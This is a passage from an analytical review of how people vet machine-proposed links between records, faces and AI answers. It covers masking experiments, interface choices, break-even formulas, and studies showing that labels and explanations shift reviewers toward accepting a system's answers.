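contribution of one record = (1/k) × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_D)

Here p₁ to p_D are the visible shares of the record's D fields. Revealing only a first name that 200 people share adds 1/200 to the total, while revealing a first name that only one person has adds 1. The program then scales the total.

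People who could click freely averaged only 7.85% of the maximum risk. That score depends on how rare the revealed values are, so it isn't the share of characters they read. Their error rate was not significantly higher than that of the group who saw everything, but the groups had only 23 and 22 members, and Kum and colleagues say they can't rule out an increase.

The group with the low cap made significantly more errors than the group with the high cap (p = 0.012, just under the study's threshold of 0.0125). The low-cap group used only 58% of their allowance on average. Some may have saved clicks for harder pairs and then not used them, although the averages can't confirm this. A designer who limits access to evidence therefore has to consider that people may leave some of it unopened even when the limit allows them to open it.

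### Masking with real records

*MiNDFIRL* is the prototype that grew out of these experiments. *Privacy-by-design* (Kum, Ragan and colleagues) reports a 2025 field evaluation with twelve reviewers at two universities. A program first settled the clear pairs, leaving 303 uncertain pairs from hospital records and 187 from an app for rheumatology patients. Two people independently reviewed each uncertain pair, and if they disagreed, two more reviewed it. A group discussion settled any remaining ties.

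The reviewers confirmed 232 matches among the hospital pairs and 84 among the app pairs, within a 30% limit on the risk score. They revealed first names most often at the hospital site and email addresses most often at the app site. Some reviewers revealed a lot early on, while others revealed almost nothing although they were well below the limit. Several found the icons for name frequency hard to interpret.

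No one knew the true answers, so the evaluation couldn't measure how accurate the reviewers were. The best available substitute is how often the first two reviewers agreed, which was 83% for the hospital pairs and 58% for the app pairs. When agreement among three of the four reviewers was enough, the figures rose to 94% and 86%, which Kum and colleagues call very strong. Two people who answered at random, each saying "same" for the share of pairs that ended up as matches, would have agreed on about 64% of the hospital pairs and 50% of the app pairs. By this rough comparison, the first two reviewers of the app data did only a little better than chance. Kum and colleagues warn that percentage agreement may overstate reliability, but they lacked the data for a measure that corrects for chance.

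The study shows that teams can settle real uncertain pairs with much of the data hidden. It had no comparison group, so we don't know whether the teams settled the pairs correctly or would have agreed more often with all the data visible.

### The score and the rationale

A score can help a reviewer decide how much time to spend on a pair. It can also influence her before she has read either record. Designers can avoid this by asking for her judgement before showing the score. If the score isn't a real probability, as with MDMbox, it can make a doubtful link look certain.

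Comet, a tool that proposes links between requirements, code and tests, displays two scores for each candidate link. One measures how similar the texts are, and the other also accounts for developers' feedback and indirect links through other items. By comparing the scores, a reviewer can see whether a link depends mainly on the wording. But if a colleague's feedback raised the second score, the reviewer shouldn't count that score and the colleague's opinion as independent evidence.

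The rationale can save the clerk time by pointing to the evidence that matters. But on the Keller screen, "same surname, same birth date" lists only the reasons for the link. A clerk who checks just those two claims will find both true and may overlook the postcode. Adding "different postcode" to the rationale gives her a discrepancy to investigate.

Li and colleagues examined eight ontology-matching tools and found that most explained a candidate link only with a similarity value or a colour. They consider this too little for an informed decision. One exception, CogZ, displays a short explanation in plain language when the user moves the pointer over a link.

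### The answers a reviewer can give

If the only buttons are "accept" and "reject", a reviewer who is unsure about a link has to guess, and the system stores her guess as a decision. In their 2019 experiment, Kum and colleagues also offered two answers but let people mark their confidence as high, moderate or low. Wrong answers tended to come with lower confidence, so an organisation could send low-confidence pairs to a second reviewer.

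An "unsure" button lets reviewers say that they can't decide. VOWLMap starts every candidate link as "unreviewed" and lets users change it to "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure". Guerreiro and colleagues had four graduate students each check 40 links, half of them wrong. The study counted "unsure" answers as misses, and the student who never chose "unsure" had the highest accuracy, at 95%. She gave two wrong answers. Two other students also gave two wrong answers, but each chose "unsure" three times, so their accuracy was 87.5%. With only four students, the study can't show whether the button reduces errors, but it does show that this way of measuring accuracy can penalise people for admitting doubt. In a hospital, an "unsure" means that someone has to look again, which is usually a much smaller problem than wrongly merging two files.

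"Ask for more" is useful when the missing evidence exists but isn't on the screen. Reviewers in the MiNDFIRL evaluation sometimes needed the full source records for a difficult pair, and the software helped them find the right ones. Without that option, a reviewer has to guess or leave the pair undecided.

Sometimes two items are related, but not in the way the system proposes. AlViz, a tool in Li and colleagues' survey, lets the user choose among six relations, including "equal", "broader than" and "narrower than". A reviewer who could only answer yes or no might accept "vehicle" and "car" as equal because they are obviously related, or reject the pair and lose a real connection.

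Some tools also let reviewers add links that the system missed, but reviewers can add wrong links too. One student who used VOWLMap added 19 links, of which nine were correct. The tool automatically gives each added link the maximum score and the status "correct", so the ten wrong ones would look as certain as any other link in the file.

### Order, grouping and preselected answers

A reviewer usually has a queue of links to check, and the arrangement of the queue can affect her answers. Li and colleagues regard ranking and grouping as ways to make the work easier, based on the limits of working memory and on features of existing tools. Their experiments used simulated answers, so they don't test how people respond to a particular order. The masking experiments don't test this either, because their groups differed in access to the data, not in the arrangement of the queue.

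The tools in the survey order their queues by different criteria. AgreementMaker first shows the links on which its matching algorithms disagree most. LogMap begins with links that conflict with other candidates, because one answer can then settle several of them. Both orders suit a reviewer who can't check thousands of links. Sorting by score is simpler, but if the first fifty links are nearly all correct, the reviewer may get used to accepting them and miss the first wrong one. A team could measure this risk by giving two groups of reviewers the same links in different orders.

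Grouping candidates helps when a record has several plausible matches, because a reviewer who sees only one may accept it as good enough. SAMBO, another tool in the survey, presents all the candidates for a term together. LogMap shows ambiguous and conflicting candidates alongside the link in question, so a reviewer can see which other links her answer would affect. A reviewer given a list may assume that one of the candidates must be right, so the list needs a "none of these" option.

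A screen can also preselect an answer. If "same person" is already ticked, a clerk who presses "next" without reading confirms the link, and the database records her click just as it would a careful decision. Leaving both answers blank avoids this but adds one click per pair. The advice to leave them blank rests on this reasoning. The participants in the masking experiments all answered in the same way, so those studies can't show how many errors a preselected answer would cause.

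Leaving a link unanswered can have a similar effect. In LogMap, the user can stop at any time, and the program then decides the remaining links by its own rules. That is reasonable for someone with thousands of links and little time, as long as the file records which links the user saw. Li and colleagues found that two tools, AlViz and COMA, don't distinguish between links the user has checked and links that are still candidates, so a reviewer who returns after a break may skip some links and check others twice.

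Bulk acceptance saves the most clicks. A button might accept every link scored above 0.95, or, as in AgreementMaker, the user might decide how many similar links her answer should influence. This works well if the links in the group are right or wrong for the same reason. But if a clerk accepts 200 links at once and 95% of them are correct, she confirms about ten wrong ones without seeing them. The database should record that she accepted them as a group, because otherwise each of the 200 will look as if someone had read it.

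## What people do when they vet proposed links

A clerk who reads those 200 links one by one may catch most of the ten wrong ones, but she will probably also reject a few that are right. Whether her review improves the list depends on how often she makes each kind of mistake and how good the list was to begin with.

### When a check removes more errors than it adds

Suppose a reviewer rejects 80% of the false links she sees and 5% of the true ones. From a list of 1,000 candidate links, 90% of them correct, she rejects 80 of the 100 false links, keeps the other 20, and rejects 45 of the 900 true links. If losing a true link counts the same as keeping a false one, she reduces the errors from 100 to 65.

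Her next list of 1,000 links is 98% correct, so it contains 20 false links. She keeps only four of those, but she also rejects 5% of the 980 true links, which is 49. Her review leaves 53 errors, compared with 20 if the organisation had accepted the list unread.

To find the point where her work stops paying, let p be the list's precision, d the share of false links she rejects, and f the share of true links she rejects. For a list of N links:

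- errors before the check = N(1 − p)
- errors after the check = N(1 − p)(1 − d) + Npf

The check lowers the number of errors if she removes more false links than she loses true ones, which means (1 − p)d > pf. Solving for p gives the break-even condition:

p < d / (d + f)

This reviewer breaks even when 94.1% of the proposed links are true (0.80 / 0.85). Catching every false link would raise the break-even point only to 95.2%. Still catching 80% of the false links but rejecting only 1% of the true ones would raise it to 98.8%. When a list is already good, avoiding the rejection of true links therefore matters more than catching the remaining false ones.

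Someone who inspects only the accepted links won't notice that she rejected 49 true ones. After the check, 931 of the 935 links left on the 98% list are correct, so its precision has risen to 99.6%.

The two kinds of error are rarely equally harmful. If a false link does k times as much harm as a lost true one, the condition becomes p / (1 − p) < kd / f. A hospital might decide that merging two different patients' files is ten times as bad as leaving one patient's files separate, which would raise the break-even point to 99.4% and make checking the 98% list worthwhile. For a team that uses links to decide which tests to run again, a missing link may be the worse error, because nobody will run the test. If k is one tenth, the same reviewer does more harm than good on any list more than 61.5% correct.

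A list can also be too poor to be worth checking, because the organisation could reject all of it unread. This table gives the errors per 1,000 links for the same reviewer, with both kinds of error counted equally:

| Correct links in the list | Accept all unread | Reject all unread | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 980 | 20 | 197 |
| 10% | 900 | 100 | 185 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 125 |
| 90% | 100 | 900 | 65 |
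| 98% | 20 | 980 | 53 |

Her review does better than both alternatives when precision is between about 17% and 94%. This supports using a review band and is consistent with the small gains from review in the South African study.

The table assumes that her two rates stay the same from list to list, which they probably don't. Most false links on a very poor list are easy to spot. The false links that remain on a very good list are the ones the matcher rated most likely to be correct, and she may well accept them too.

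Some research on tracing tools leaves out the reviewer's mistakes. Dekhtyar, Hayes and Smith (2011), in *Towards a Model of Analyst Effort for Traceability Research*, estimate the work involved in checking and completing a list of proposed links, assuming that the reviewer judges every candidate correctly. They count one unit of effort for each candidate she reads and α units for each missing link she has to find herself, reduced by the share of all pairs she has already seen. In this model, reading candidates is a better use of her time than searching by hand as long as the list's precision is above 1/α. In one of their examples, a tool proposes 6,000 links, 300 of them true. A reviewer who rejected 80% of the false links and 5% of the true ones would confirm 285 true links and 1,140 false ones, so four out of five links in her finished list would be wrong.

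### Eighty-four students and a list of links

Those error rates are invented. In *On Human Analyst Performance in Assisted Requirements Tracing*, Dekhtyar, Dekhtyar and colleagues (2011) analysed how 84 students in software engineering courses at two American universities vetted lists of proposed links. They included 26 students from an experiment that the research group had reported a year earlier.

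The students worked on ChangeStyle, a small program that formats Java code, with 32 requirements and 17 tests. The researchers had reviewed the 544 possible pairs and agreed on 23 true links. Each student received a list of candidate links whose precision and recall the researchers had set in advance, and had about an hour to reject wrong links, add missing ones and hand in a final list. Thirty-three students used a tracing tool called RETRO, 13 used a simplified version of it, and 38 worked on paper.

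Dekhtyar and colleagues scored the lists by precision, recall and F2, which combines the two but favours recall:

F2 = 5 / (4/recall + 1/precision)

A list with 100% recall and 50% precision scores 83%, while one with those figures reversed scores only 56%. The researchers sorted the students into four groups by whether their starting lists had precision and recall above or below 50%. The table's starting averages are the final averages minus the average changes.

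| Starting list | Students | Precision, start to end | Recall, start to end | Change in F2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low precision, low recall | 10 | 26% to 64% | 31% to 65% | +35.5 |
| Low precision, high recall | 26 | 32% to 53% | 72% to 61% | +6.3 |
| High precision, low recall | 14 | 76% to 61% | 29% to 53% | +11.1 |
| High precision, high recall | 34 | 75% to 73% | 72% to 64% | −7.0 |

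Students who started with the worst lists improved them a great deal. Those who started with the best lists made them slightly worse on average, and the drop in recall amounted to fewer than two true links per student. None of the 84 students handed in the correct list, although collectively they found all 23 true links.

The best starting lists held roughly 16 or 17 true links and five false ones. A hypothetical reviewer who rejected 80% of the false links and only 5% of the true ones would have raised such a list's precision to about 94% and lowered its recall to 68%. The students ended with 73% precision and 64% recall, even though they could also add links. By that comparison, the assumed rejection rates are optimistic for beginners.

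The students' final lists also tended to converge on one "hot spot" of recall and precision, according to *Automated Requirements Traceability* (2010), Cuddeback's thesis on the 33 students who used RETRO. Most final lists in the larger group scored between 50% and 70% on both measures. Students shortened long lists and added to short ones, and they seemed to have a good sense of how many true links there should be. A list of the right length has equal precision and recall whichever links it contains, so a student can get the length right and still have a third of the links wrong.

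### What the experiment can support

If all students end at about the same level, those who start above it must go down and those who start below it must go up. This would happen even if students ignored their lists and traced the links from scratch, reaching about 60% on both measures, so the results don't necessarily mean that good lists make people careless.

The same rate of mistakes can lower a good list's score and raise a poor one's, because a good list has few errors to correct and many true links to lose, while a poor list has many errors and few true links. This isn't quite regression to the mean, which happens when researchers select people or lists for scores that were partly luck. Here the researchers had set the quality of every starting list, so it didn't depend on luck.

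All the students in the experiment received candidate links, even those working on paper. Because no group started from an empty list, the experiment can't show whether the lists helped, or how much.

The students who started with the worst lists finished with an average F2 of 64.3, and those who started with the best finished with 65.1, although their starting lists had been about 43 points apart. Starting F2 explained only about 5% of the variation in final F2. The quality of the starting list did have a significant effect on final precision, but not on final recall. If a company's reviewers worked like these students, most of the improvement from a better matcher could disappear during review.

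Dekhtyar and colleagues also asked the students to rate, from 0 to 5, how much effort they had put into checking the proposed links. The 14 who answered 4 or 5 lost 24 points of recall on average, or between five and six true links each, while the 62 who gave lower answers gained five points. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the precision and recall of the starting lists.

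Part of this loss in recall follows from how the task works. A student who only checks proposed links and never looks for missing ones can only keep recall level or lower it. Most of the 14 also started with high-recall lists, so they had more true links to lose. They reported their effort afterwards, and some may have given a high number because they had struggled. The researchers tested eleven factors, and if none of them mattered, at least one result as strong as the one for recall (p = 0.023) would still turn up by chance in more than a fifth of such sets. The evidence for final F2 is stronger (p = 0.008). The loss still needs explaining, because these students must each have rejected several true links while trying to be thorough.

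Experience, time spent, confidence, the tool, and the university made no significant difference. The results for the tool and the university suggest that the pattern doesn't depend on one piece of software or one classroom. The result for experience is much weaker, because the study compared students who had done a little tracing with students who had done none. It included no professionals who had traced requirements for years.

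Other limits affect how well the figures apply elsewhere. The students got extra credit however well they did, and they all worked on the same small program, written by other students. The researchers made the answer key themselves, so a student who understood "covers" differently would be marked wrong for a defensible answer. The students also judged each link from the texts of the requirement and the test, with no stated reason for the link, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done with a rationale.

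### Long looks and wrong answers

According to Dekhtyar and colleagues, a follow-up with more detailed records found that many participants confirmed false links, often the same ones. A few pairs apparently looked right to almost everybody, so a second reviewer with the same texts would probably accept them too. All participants also had stretches in which they made many correct decisions in a row. Niu, Mahmoud and colleagues (2013), in *Departures from Optimality*, summarise another finding from that work, that students often decided wrongly on links they had spent a long time on. Difficult pairs may simply take longer, so this doesn't mean that a reviewer should hurry.

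Niu and colleagues watched six analysts check links between the requirements and the code of a healthcare system, and compared the analysts with a mathematical model of how animals look for food. For example, a bird picking berries spends time both flying between bushes and picking at each one. According to the model, it gets the most berries per minute, counting flying time, if it leaves a bush as soon as another minute there would bring fewer berries than its average minute. It should also skip any bush that would yield fewer berries per minute than it could expect elsewhere.

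By this standard, the analysts examined far too many kinds of candidates and spent much too long on the ones that yielded little. The comparison can help decide where a tool should help, but six people are too few to estimate how common the habit is. The standard also judges time by how quickly the work gets done. Someone who certifies medical software may be right to spend an extra minute on a doubtful link, even if that minute is wasted under the model.

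Such minutes are hard to avoid because most of the links on these lists are wrong. Niu and colleagues report that text-matching tools of that period could usually reach 90% recall, but only at a precision of 5% to 30%. At 10% precision, a reviewer has nine wrong links to read and reject for every right one. If she rejected 80% of the wrong links and 5% of the right ones, she would finish a list of 1,000 with 95 right links and 180 wrong ones.

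### What counts and overrides reveal

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have no record of which links are correct. They can still measure how often reviewers agree with each other or disagree with the software, but both figures are easy to misread.

*Enhancing Patient Identification Accuracy in Shared Child Health Records* (Sorsavanh, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looked for duplicates among 20,433 child health records from Laos. Many babies there get a placeholder name first, and one such name, "Eanoi", appeared about 500 times. The researchers grouped records with the same birth date, sex and village, which left 5,740 to examine. Three trained reviewers then applied 21 written rules for which combinations of names counted as a match.

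Three reviewers marked 3,409, 3,311 and 3,240 records as matches. After discussing their differences, they settled on 3,191, fewer than any of them had marked alone. The reviewer with the highest count must have marked at least 218 records that the final version left out. The Fellegi–Sunter program that the researchers tested marked 327 such records. The reviewers may have disagreed more than the totals suggest, since two people can both mark 3,300 records without marking the same ones.

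Agreement among reviewers doesn't prove that a link is accurate either. One rule counts two records as one child if birth date, sex, village and both parents' names agree, even if the child's name differs. The rule makes sense for a baby who was "Eanoi" in one record and has a permanent name in the next, but it also merges same-sex twins. Three reviewers who follow it carefully will all match the twins, and their consensus will be recorded as a correct match. Sorsavanh and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't tell twins apart.

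Override rates have a different problem, because people may review only the uncertain links. In *DM-FS*, Verrey (2025) built a database of fatal shootings by and of police officers in the United States. A program linked the names of police agencies to official ID codes, and Verrey reviewed a link if the names matched only approximately or several codes were possible. He overrode 576 of the 842 links he reviewed, or 68%.

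Most of the false links came from a handful of agencies, although the rejections look like a strict reviewer correcting a poor program. For "California State University", for example, the program proposed the police of twelve campuses. Only the campus named in the news reports could be right, so one vague name produced a series of rejections.

The same project used other rules to choose links for review when it matched victims' names across three databases, and the override rates were completely different:

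| What sent the link to review | Reviewed | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Agency name matched approximately, or several codes possible | 842 | 576 (68%) |
| Victim's name matched only approximately | 291 | 4 (1%) |
| Several people matched, or dates of death more than three days apart | 130 | 113 (87%) |

Many links in the last row involved people whose names the police had not released, so the databases listed several different victims as "Not Disclosed". The three sets contained very different shares of wrong links, and there is no sign that Verrey was careless with the 291 approximate names and strict with the others. We can learn little about a reviewer from an override rate without knowing how many links the reviewer should have overridden.

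The 291 approximate names also show that vetting a mostly accurate list helps only if the reviewer rejects very few true links. If all of Verrey's decisions were correct, the list contained four false links, and wrongly rejecting four true ones would have cancelled the benefit of removing the false ones. He may have wrongly rejected very few, since he consulted news stories as well as dates and cities, but the paper doesn't report an independent check of his decisions.

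Perfect agreement between a reviewer and the expected answers can be weaker evidence than it seems. *Better Retrieval, Limited Clustering Gains* (Qi, Li and Guo, 2026) tested software that works out which company names in different languages belong to the same company. The labels came from GLEIF, an international register that lists companies under fixed identifiers. One reviewer audited the labels by examining 137 pairs with the help of AI, without seeing the software's answers. The reviewer judged 92 pairs to be the same company and 44 to be different companies, left one undecided, and agreed with the labels on all 136 decided pairs.

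However, for 107 of the 137 pairs, the reviewer cited only pages based on the register's identifiers, so the audit had largely compared the register with itself. If the register had wrongly listed two companies under one identifier, those pages would have seemed to confirm the error. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the labels as independently verified. A records clerk has the same problem when she compares birth dates from a clinic and a hospital if the clinic copied its date from the hospital's file. A match shows only that the clinic copied the date correctly.

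### Picking a face from a list of candidates

Experiments on face recognition are better controlled, because the researchers know who is in the photographs. When someone applies for a passport, software can search millions of old passport photos for the same face under another name. It returns the most similar photos without an explanation, and an officer decides whether any of them shows the applicant.

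*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) recreated this task with real Australian passport photos. Each applicant's photo appeared above eight candidates that commercial software had picked from a database of more than a million. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar candidate with an older photo of the applicant. They also shuffled the candidates so participants couldn't tell how the software had ranked them.

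In one experiment, 36 students gave the right answer for 45% of adults, 41% of adolescents and 39% of children. The older photos were on average almost ten years old for adults and about six for adolescents and children. In another experiment, three groups had 18 seconds for each list. The 48 untrained participants got 47.6% right, the 24 passport officers who used this software at work got 48.1%, and the seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in suspected fraud cases, got 69.1%.

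A person who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, because half the lists had no match, but would never have caught a fraud. Overall accuracy therefore isn't a good measure of usefulness, though the comparison gives a sense of how many wrong faces people picked. White and colleagues suggest that the software itself made the task harder, because it can find eight people among a million strangers who closely resemble the applicant. A researcher picking photos by hand from a small collection can't do that. Similarly, a record matcher that searches a national register will probably find more convincing wrong Kellers than one that searches a single clinic.

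The passport officers' individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, and their accuracy had no significant relationship with how long they had been employed. White, Kemp and colleagues' *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014) had found the same when officers compared photos with people standing in front of them. Those officers accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photos. The seven examiners in the later experiment did much better, but the experiment can't show whether that was due to training, natural talent or the feedback they get at work. They picked fewer wrong faces than the other groups but overlooked the right one just as often.

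Real fraud is much rarer than in the experiment. White and colleagues cite an estimate of one in 400 applications, and laboratory studies in which people missed more mismatches when only a tenth of the cases were mismatches. They expect people to perform worse at work than in their test. By the same effect, a reviewer may catch a smaller share of false links when a list contains few of them. Long sessions may also make reviewers miss more. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, cite studies in which people became considerably worse at spotting mismatches over a single long session.

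Fingerprint examiners also work with candidates from a computer search. In 2012, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues studied how information from such a search biases expert examiners.

### When the system gives its verdict first

Many confirmation screens show a verdict or a score along with the two items. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested how a verdict affects people's judgement. They gave 376 volunteers pairs of faces on paper and asked how certain they were that each pair showed the same person, on a scale from −3 ("absolutely certain these are different people") to 3 ("absolutely certain this is the same person"). Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told that either a computer or a human had chosen it. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half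 saw the other, so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched.

The labels moved the answers by about one step on the scale, such as the step from "not sure" to "somewhat certain". It made no difference whether the decision supposedly came from a computer or a human, although the volunteers said they trusted humans less.

Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory to find out whether the labels had changed the volunteers' *sensitivity* or their *criterion*. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell pairs of the same face from pairs of different faces, and the criterion is how similar two faces must look before she calls them the same. The labels changed the volunteers' criterion, so that after reading "same person" they needed less resemblance to agree. Their sensitivity didn't change, so the labels had apparently not distracted them from the faces.

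For a reviewer of links, such a shift would change both of the rates in the break-even condition. Take the reviewer who rejects 80% of false links and 5% of true ones, and suppose the word "match" on the screen makes her more willing to accept. If her sensitivity stays the same and she now rejects only 1% of the true links, the theory's standard formula implies that she will reject about 56% of the false ones. The effect on 1,000 links depends on the list:

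| Correct links in the list | Errors with her own criterion | Errors after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 125 | about 225 |
| 90% | 65 | about 53 |
| 98% | 53 | about 19 |

When the system is usually right, reviewers who lean towards its answer make fewer errors in total. In the review band, where about half the pairs are wrong, leaning towards its answer almost doubles their errors, so a screen that shows "match" beside every candidate does the most harm there. Even when the system is usually right, these reviewers let more false links through than they otherwise would, and a hospital may fear those errors most.

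The theory alone doesn't establish how people respond when the system's verdict is usually right, but other experiments point the same way. Fysh and Bindemann used labels that were correct for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest. According to the summary in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people were more accurate when the label was right and less accurate when it was wrong, even though the researchers had told them to ignore the labels. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the algorithm's decision had more influence when the faces were masked, which suggests that people rely on the verdict more when they can see less for themselves.

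A person and a system could in principle do better together than either does alone. According to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, this requires the person to correct the system's errors and defer to it where she would have been wrong herself. In the few face-pair experiments the paper reviews, the combined performance fell well short of this. The people in those experiments had little basis for choosing between their own impression and the system's. Like a clerk who sees "match" without a reason, they couldn't tell from the label whether the software had relied on the shape of the ears or on the lighting.

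## Whether a displayed reason helps people catch a wrong answer

A clerk who sees only the word "match" can trust it or ignore it. If the screen also shows a reason, she has something to check and may catch more wrong links. For example, if the only reason given for joining two files is "same surname", and the surname is a common one like Müller, she can see that the evidence is weak. But she may also catch fewer wrong links, because a link shown with reasons looks as if someone has already checked it.

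Both effects can occur on the same list, so an experiment has to report separately on the cases the system got right and the cases it got wrong. In this invented example, reviewers check 1,000 candidate links, of which 900 are true:

| | No rationale | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
| True links accepted (of 900) | 765 | 855 |
| False links rejected (of 100) | 70 | 30 |
| Correct decisions (of 1,000) | 835 | 885 |

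With a reason displayed, the reviewers' accuracy rises from 83.5% to 88.5%, but they accept 70 false links instead of 30. They also accept more true links, and accuracy improves because most links are true. Accepting all 1,000 links without reading them would have given 90% accuracy.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews experiments in which people made decisions with advice from an AI system. In one group of early studies, explanations raised people's accuracy. But the system was much better at the task than the people were, and people with explanations still did no better than the system alone. They could have improved simply by agreeing with it more often.

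In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues used a system that was about as accurate as their participants. On three datasets, people and the system together did better than either alone, which researchers call *complementary performance*. Explanations didn't increase that gain. They made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

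### When a reason shortens the check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In their main example, a system reports that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit, and the user has to decide whether that is true. Without an explanation, she has to solve the maze herself or trust the system. If the system draws its path, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

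Mathematicians know many problems of this kind, in which finding a solution can take enormously long but checking one is quick. The gain can be calculated. Suppose the system is right in a share a of cases, the person working alone is right in a share h, and she can always tell whether the system's answer is correct. She accepts its right answers and works out the rest herself, so the accuracy of the two together is:

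a + (1 − a) × h

Even an inaccurate system can be useful if its answers are easy to check. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a system sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time. A person who is right 80% of the time would reach 82% with its help.

Whether a display gives people enough information to check the answer matters more than what kind of display it is. If a system says Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. The same highlighting fails when a system calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects and the theme, but the review concludes that the film was terrible. The highlighted phrases are in the review, but they don't show the reader that the answer is wrong.

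An explanation could also help by revealing a flaw in the system's reasoning, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this seldom works, because systems often make mistakes for believable reasons. The system may also be right for a bad reason, and a person who notices this may reject a correct answer. Even if she doesn't, she has to solve the problem from scratch.

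Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 comparisons from published studies. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of these, and people reached complementary performance in all five. People reached it in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also reached it without the explanation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the studies' results had appeared, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

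An explanation that makes checking possible helps only if people bother to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the costs and benefits of checking against those of relying on the system. In five studies, 731 participants worked on mazes with a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money was at stake.

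A simplified version of this idea is that a reviewer checks a link if

(1 − p) × d × L > c

Here p is the probability she assigns to the link being correct, d is her chance of spotting an error if the link is wrong, L is the time she would lose to a missed error, and c is the time checking takes. Suppose she thinks one link in ten is wrong, would spot 80% of the errors, and would need 30 minutes to repair a wrongly merged file. Checking would save her an average of 2.4 minutes of repair work, so a four-minute check isn't worthwhile. If the rationale points her to the deciding entry and cuts the check to one minute, checking becomes worthwhile. But if reading the rationale also makes her think only one link in fifty is wrong, the expected saving falls to about half a minute, and she will skip even the one-minute check.

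A rationale's two effects enter this inequality through c and p. A conscientious hospital can't rely on its clerks to judge how much effort to make, because L includes only the harm to the clerk, and a patient who gets a stranger's allergies on her record is harmed much more.

Accepting a wrong answer isn't always a mistake in judgement. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and a system that is right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure and defers to the system, her choice is sensible even when the system turns out to be wrong. They therefore prefer to ask whether she relied on whichever was more likely to be right. That is a fair way to judge a reviewer, but an organisation still needs to know how many false links its reviewers accept.

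### The source, a few passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check an AI's answers against a whole document, against a few passages from it, or with the help of an explanation. They recruited 162 people through Prolific, 54 for each form of help. Each person judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about endangered animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

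GPT-OSS:20B, a small open model from OpenAI, produced the answers. All its original answers were correct, so the researchers also asked it for plausible wrong ones. According to one article, leaving food for predators reduced attacks on the nests of capercaillie (a large grouse) from 53% to 22%. The wrong answer was that breeding success rose by 35% and predator sightings fell by 70%.

One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a search program had picked as the best match for the words of the question and answer. The remaining group saw an explanation the model had written about the answer.

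The first three rows of this table are the averages that Irons and colleagues report. The last two follow from those averages if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, so they are approximate.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
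| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy (p = 0.08), and they were equally confident. But people who saw explanations caught far fewer of the wrong answers, a difference that was highly significant in the researchers' analysis (p < 0.001). They also trusted the AI that supplied the answers more than the other groups did, although they trusted the explanations no more than the others trusted the article or the passages.

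The explanations seem to have changed how readily people accepted answers more than how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones. Applying the standard signal-detection formula to the approximate figures gives a sensitivity of about 2.0 with the article, 1.9 with the passages and 1.8 with the explanations. The labels in the face experiments had the same kind of effect.

Because of this shift, the ranking of the groups depends on how often the system is right. If 90% of the answers had been correct and people had kept the same habits, the explanation group would have scored about 92% and the article group about 89%. A company that measured only average accuracy would therefore choose the explanations. But out of 1,000 answers, the explanation group would have let about 60 wrong ones through, compared with 26 for the article group.

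The experiment probably shows the effect of explanations at their most persuasive. The researchers prompted the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. For some wrong answers, the model ignored its instructions and explained why they were wrong. The explanation group couldn't open the article, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done with the explanation and the article side by side. It also doesn't show how often people skip the material altogether, because the researchers excluded articles on which participants had barely opened it.

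All three groups were about equally accurate on short answers, such as a place or a device, but on lists and summaries the explanation group was significantly less accurate than the article group. The passage group accepted fewer lists and summaries than the article group, perhaps because their three paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm everything in a summary and people rejected what they couldn't confirm. Reviewers who see only excerpts when checking links might reject true links for the same reason.

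### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked people to check whether sentences in answers from the company's Gemini model were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers showed people different parts of this output, whereas Irons and colleagues had given each group a different kind of help.

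On the full set of 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and unaided people 75.1%. The main comparison used only the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. It was right on about 60% of these, which makes them a fair counterpart to the review band. The researchers assigned Prolific users to ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group had no help, and each of the other nine saw a different selection from the assistant's output.

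| What people saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% |
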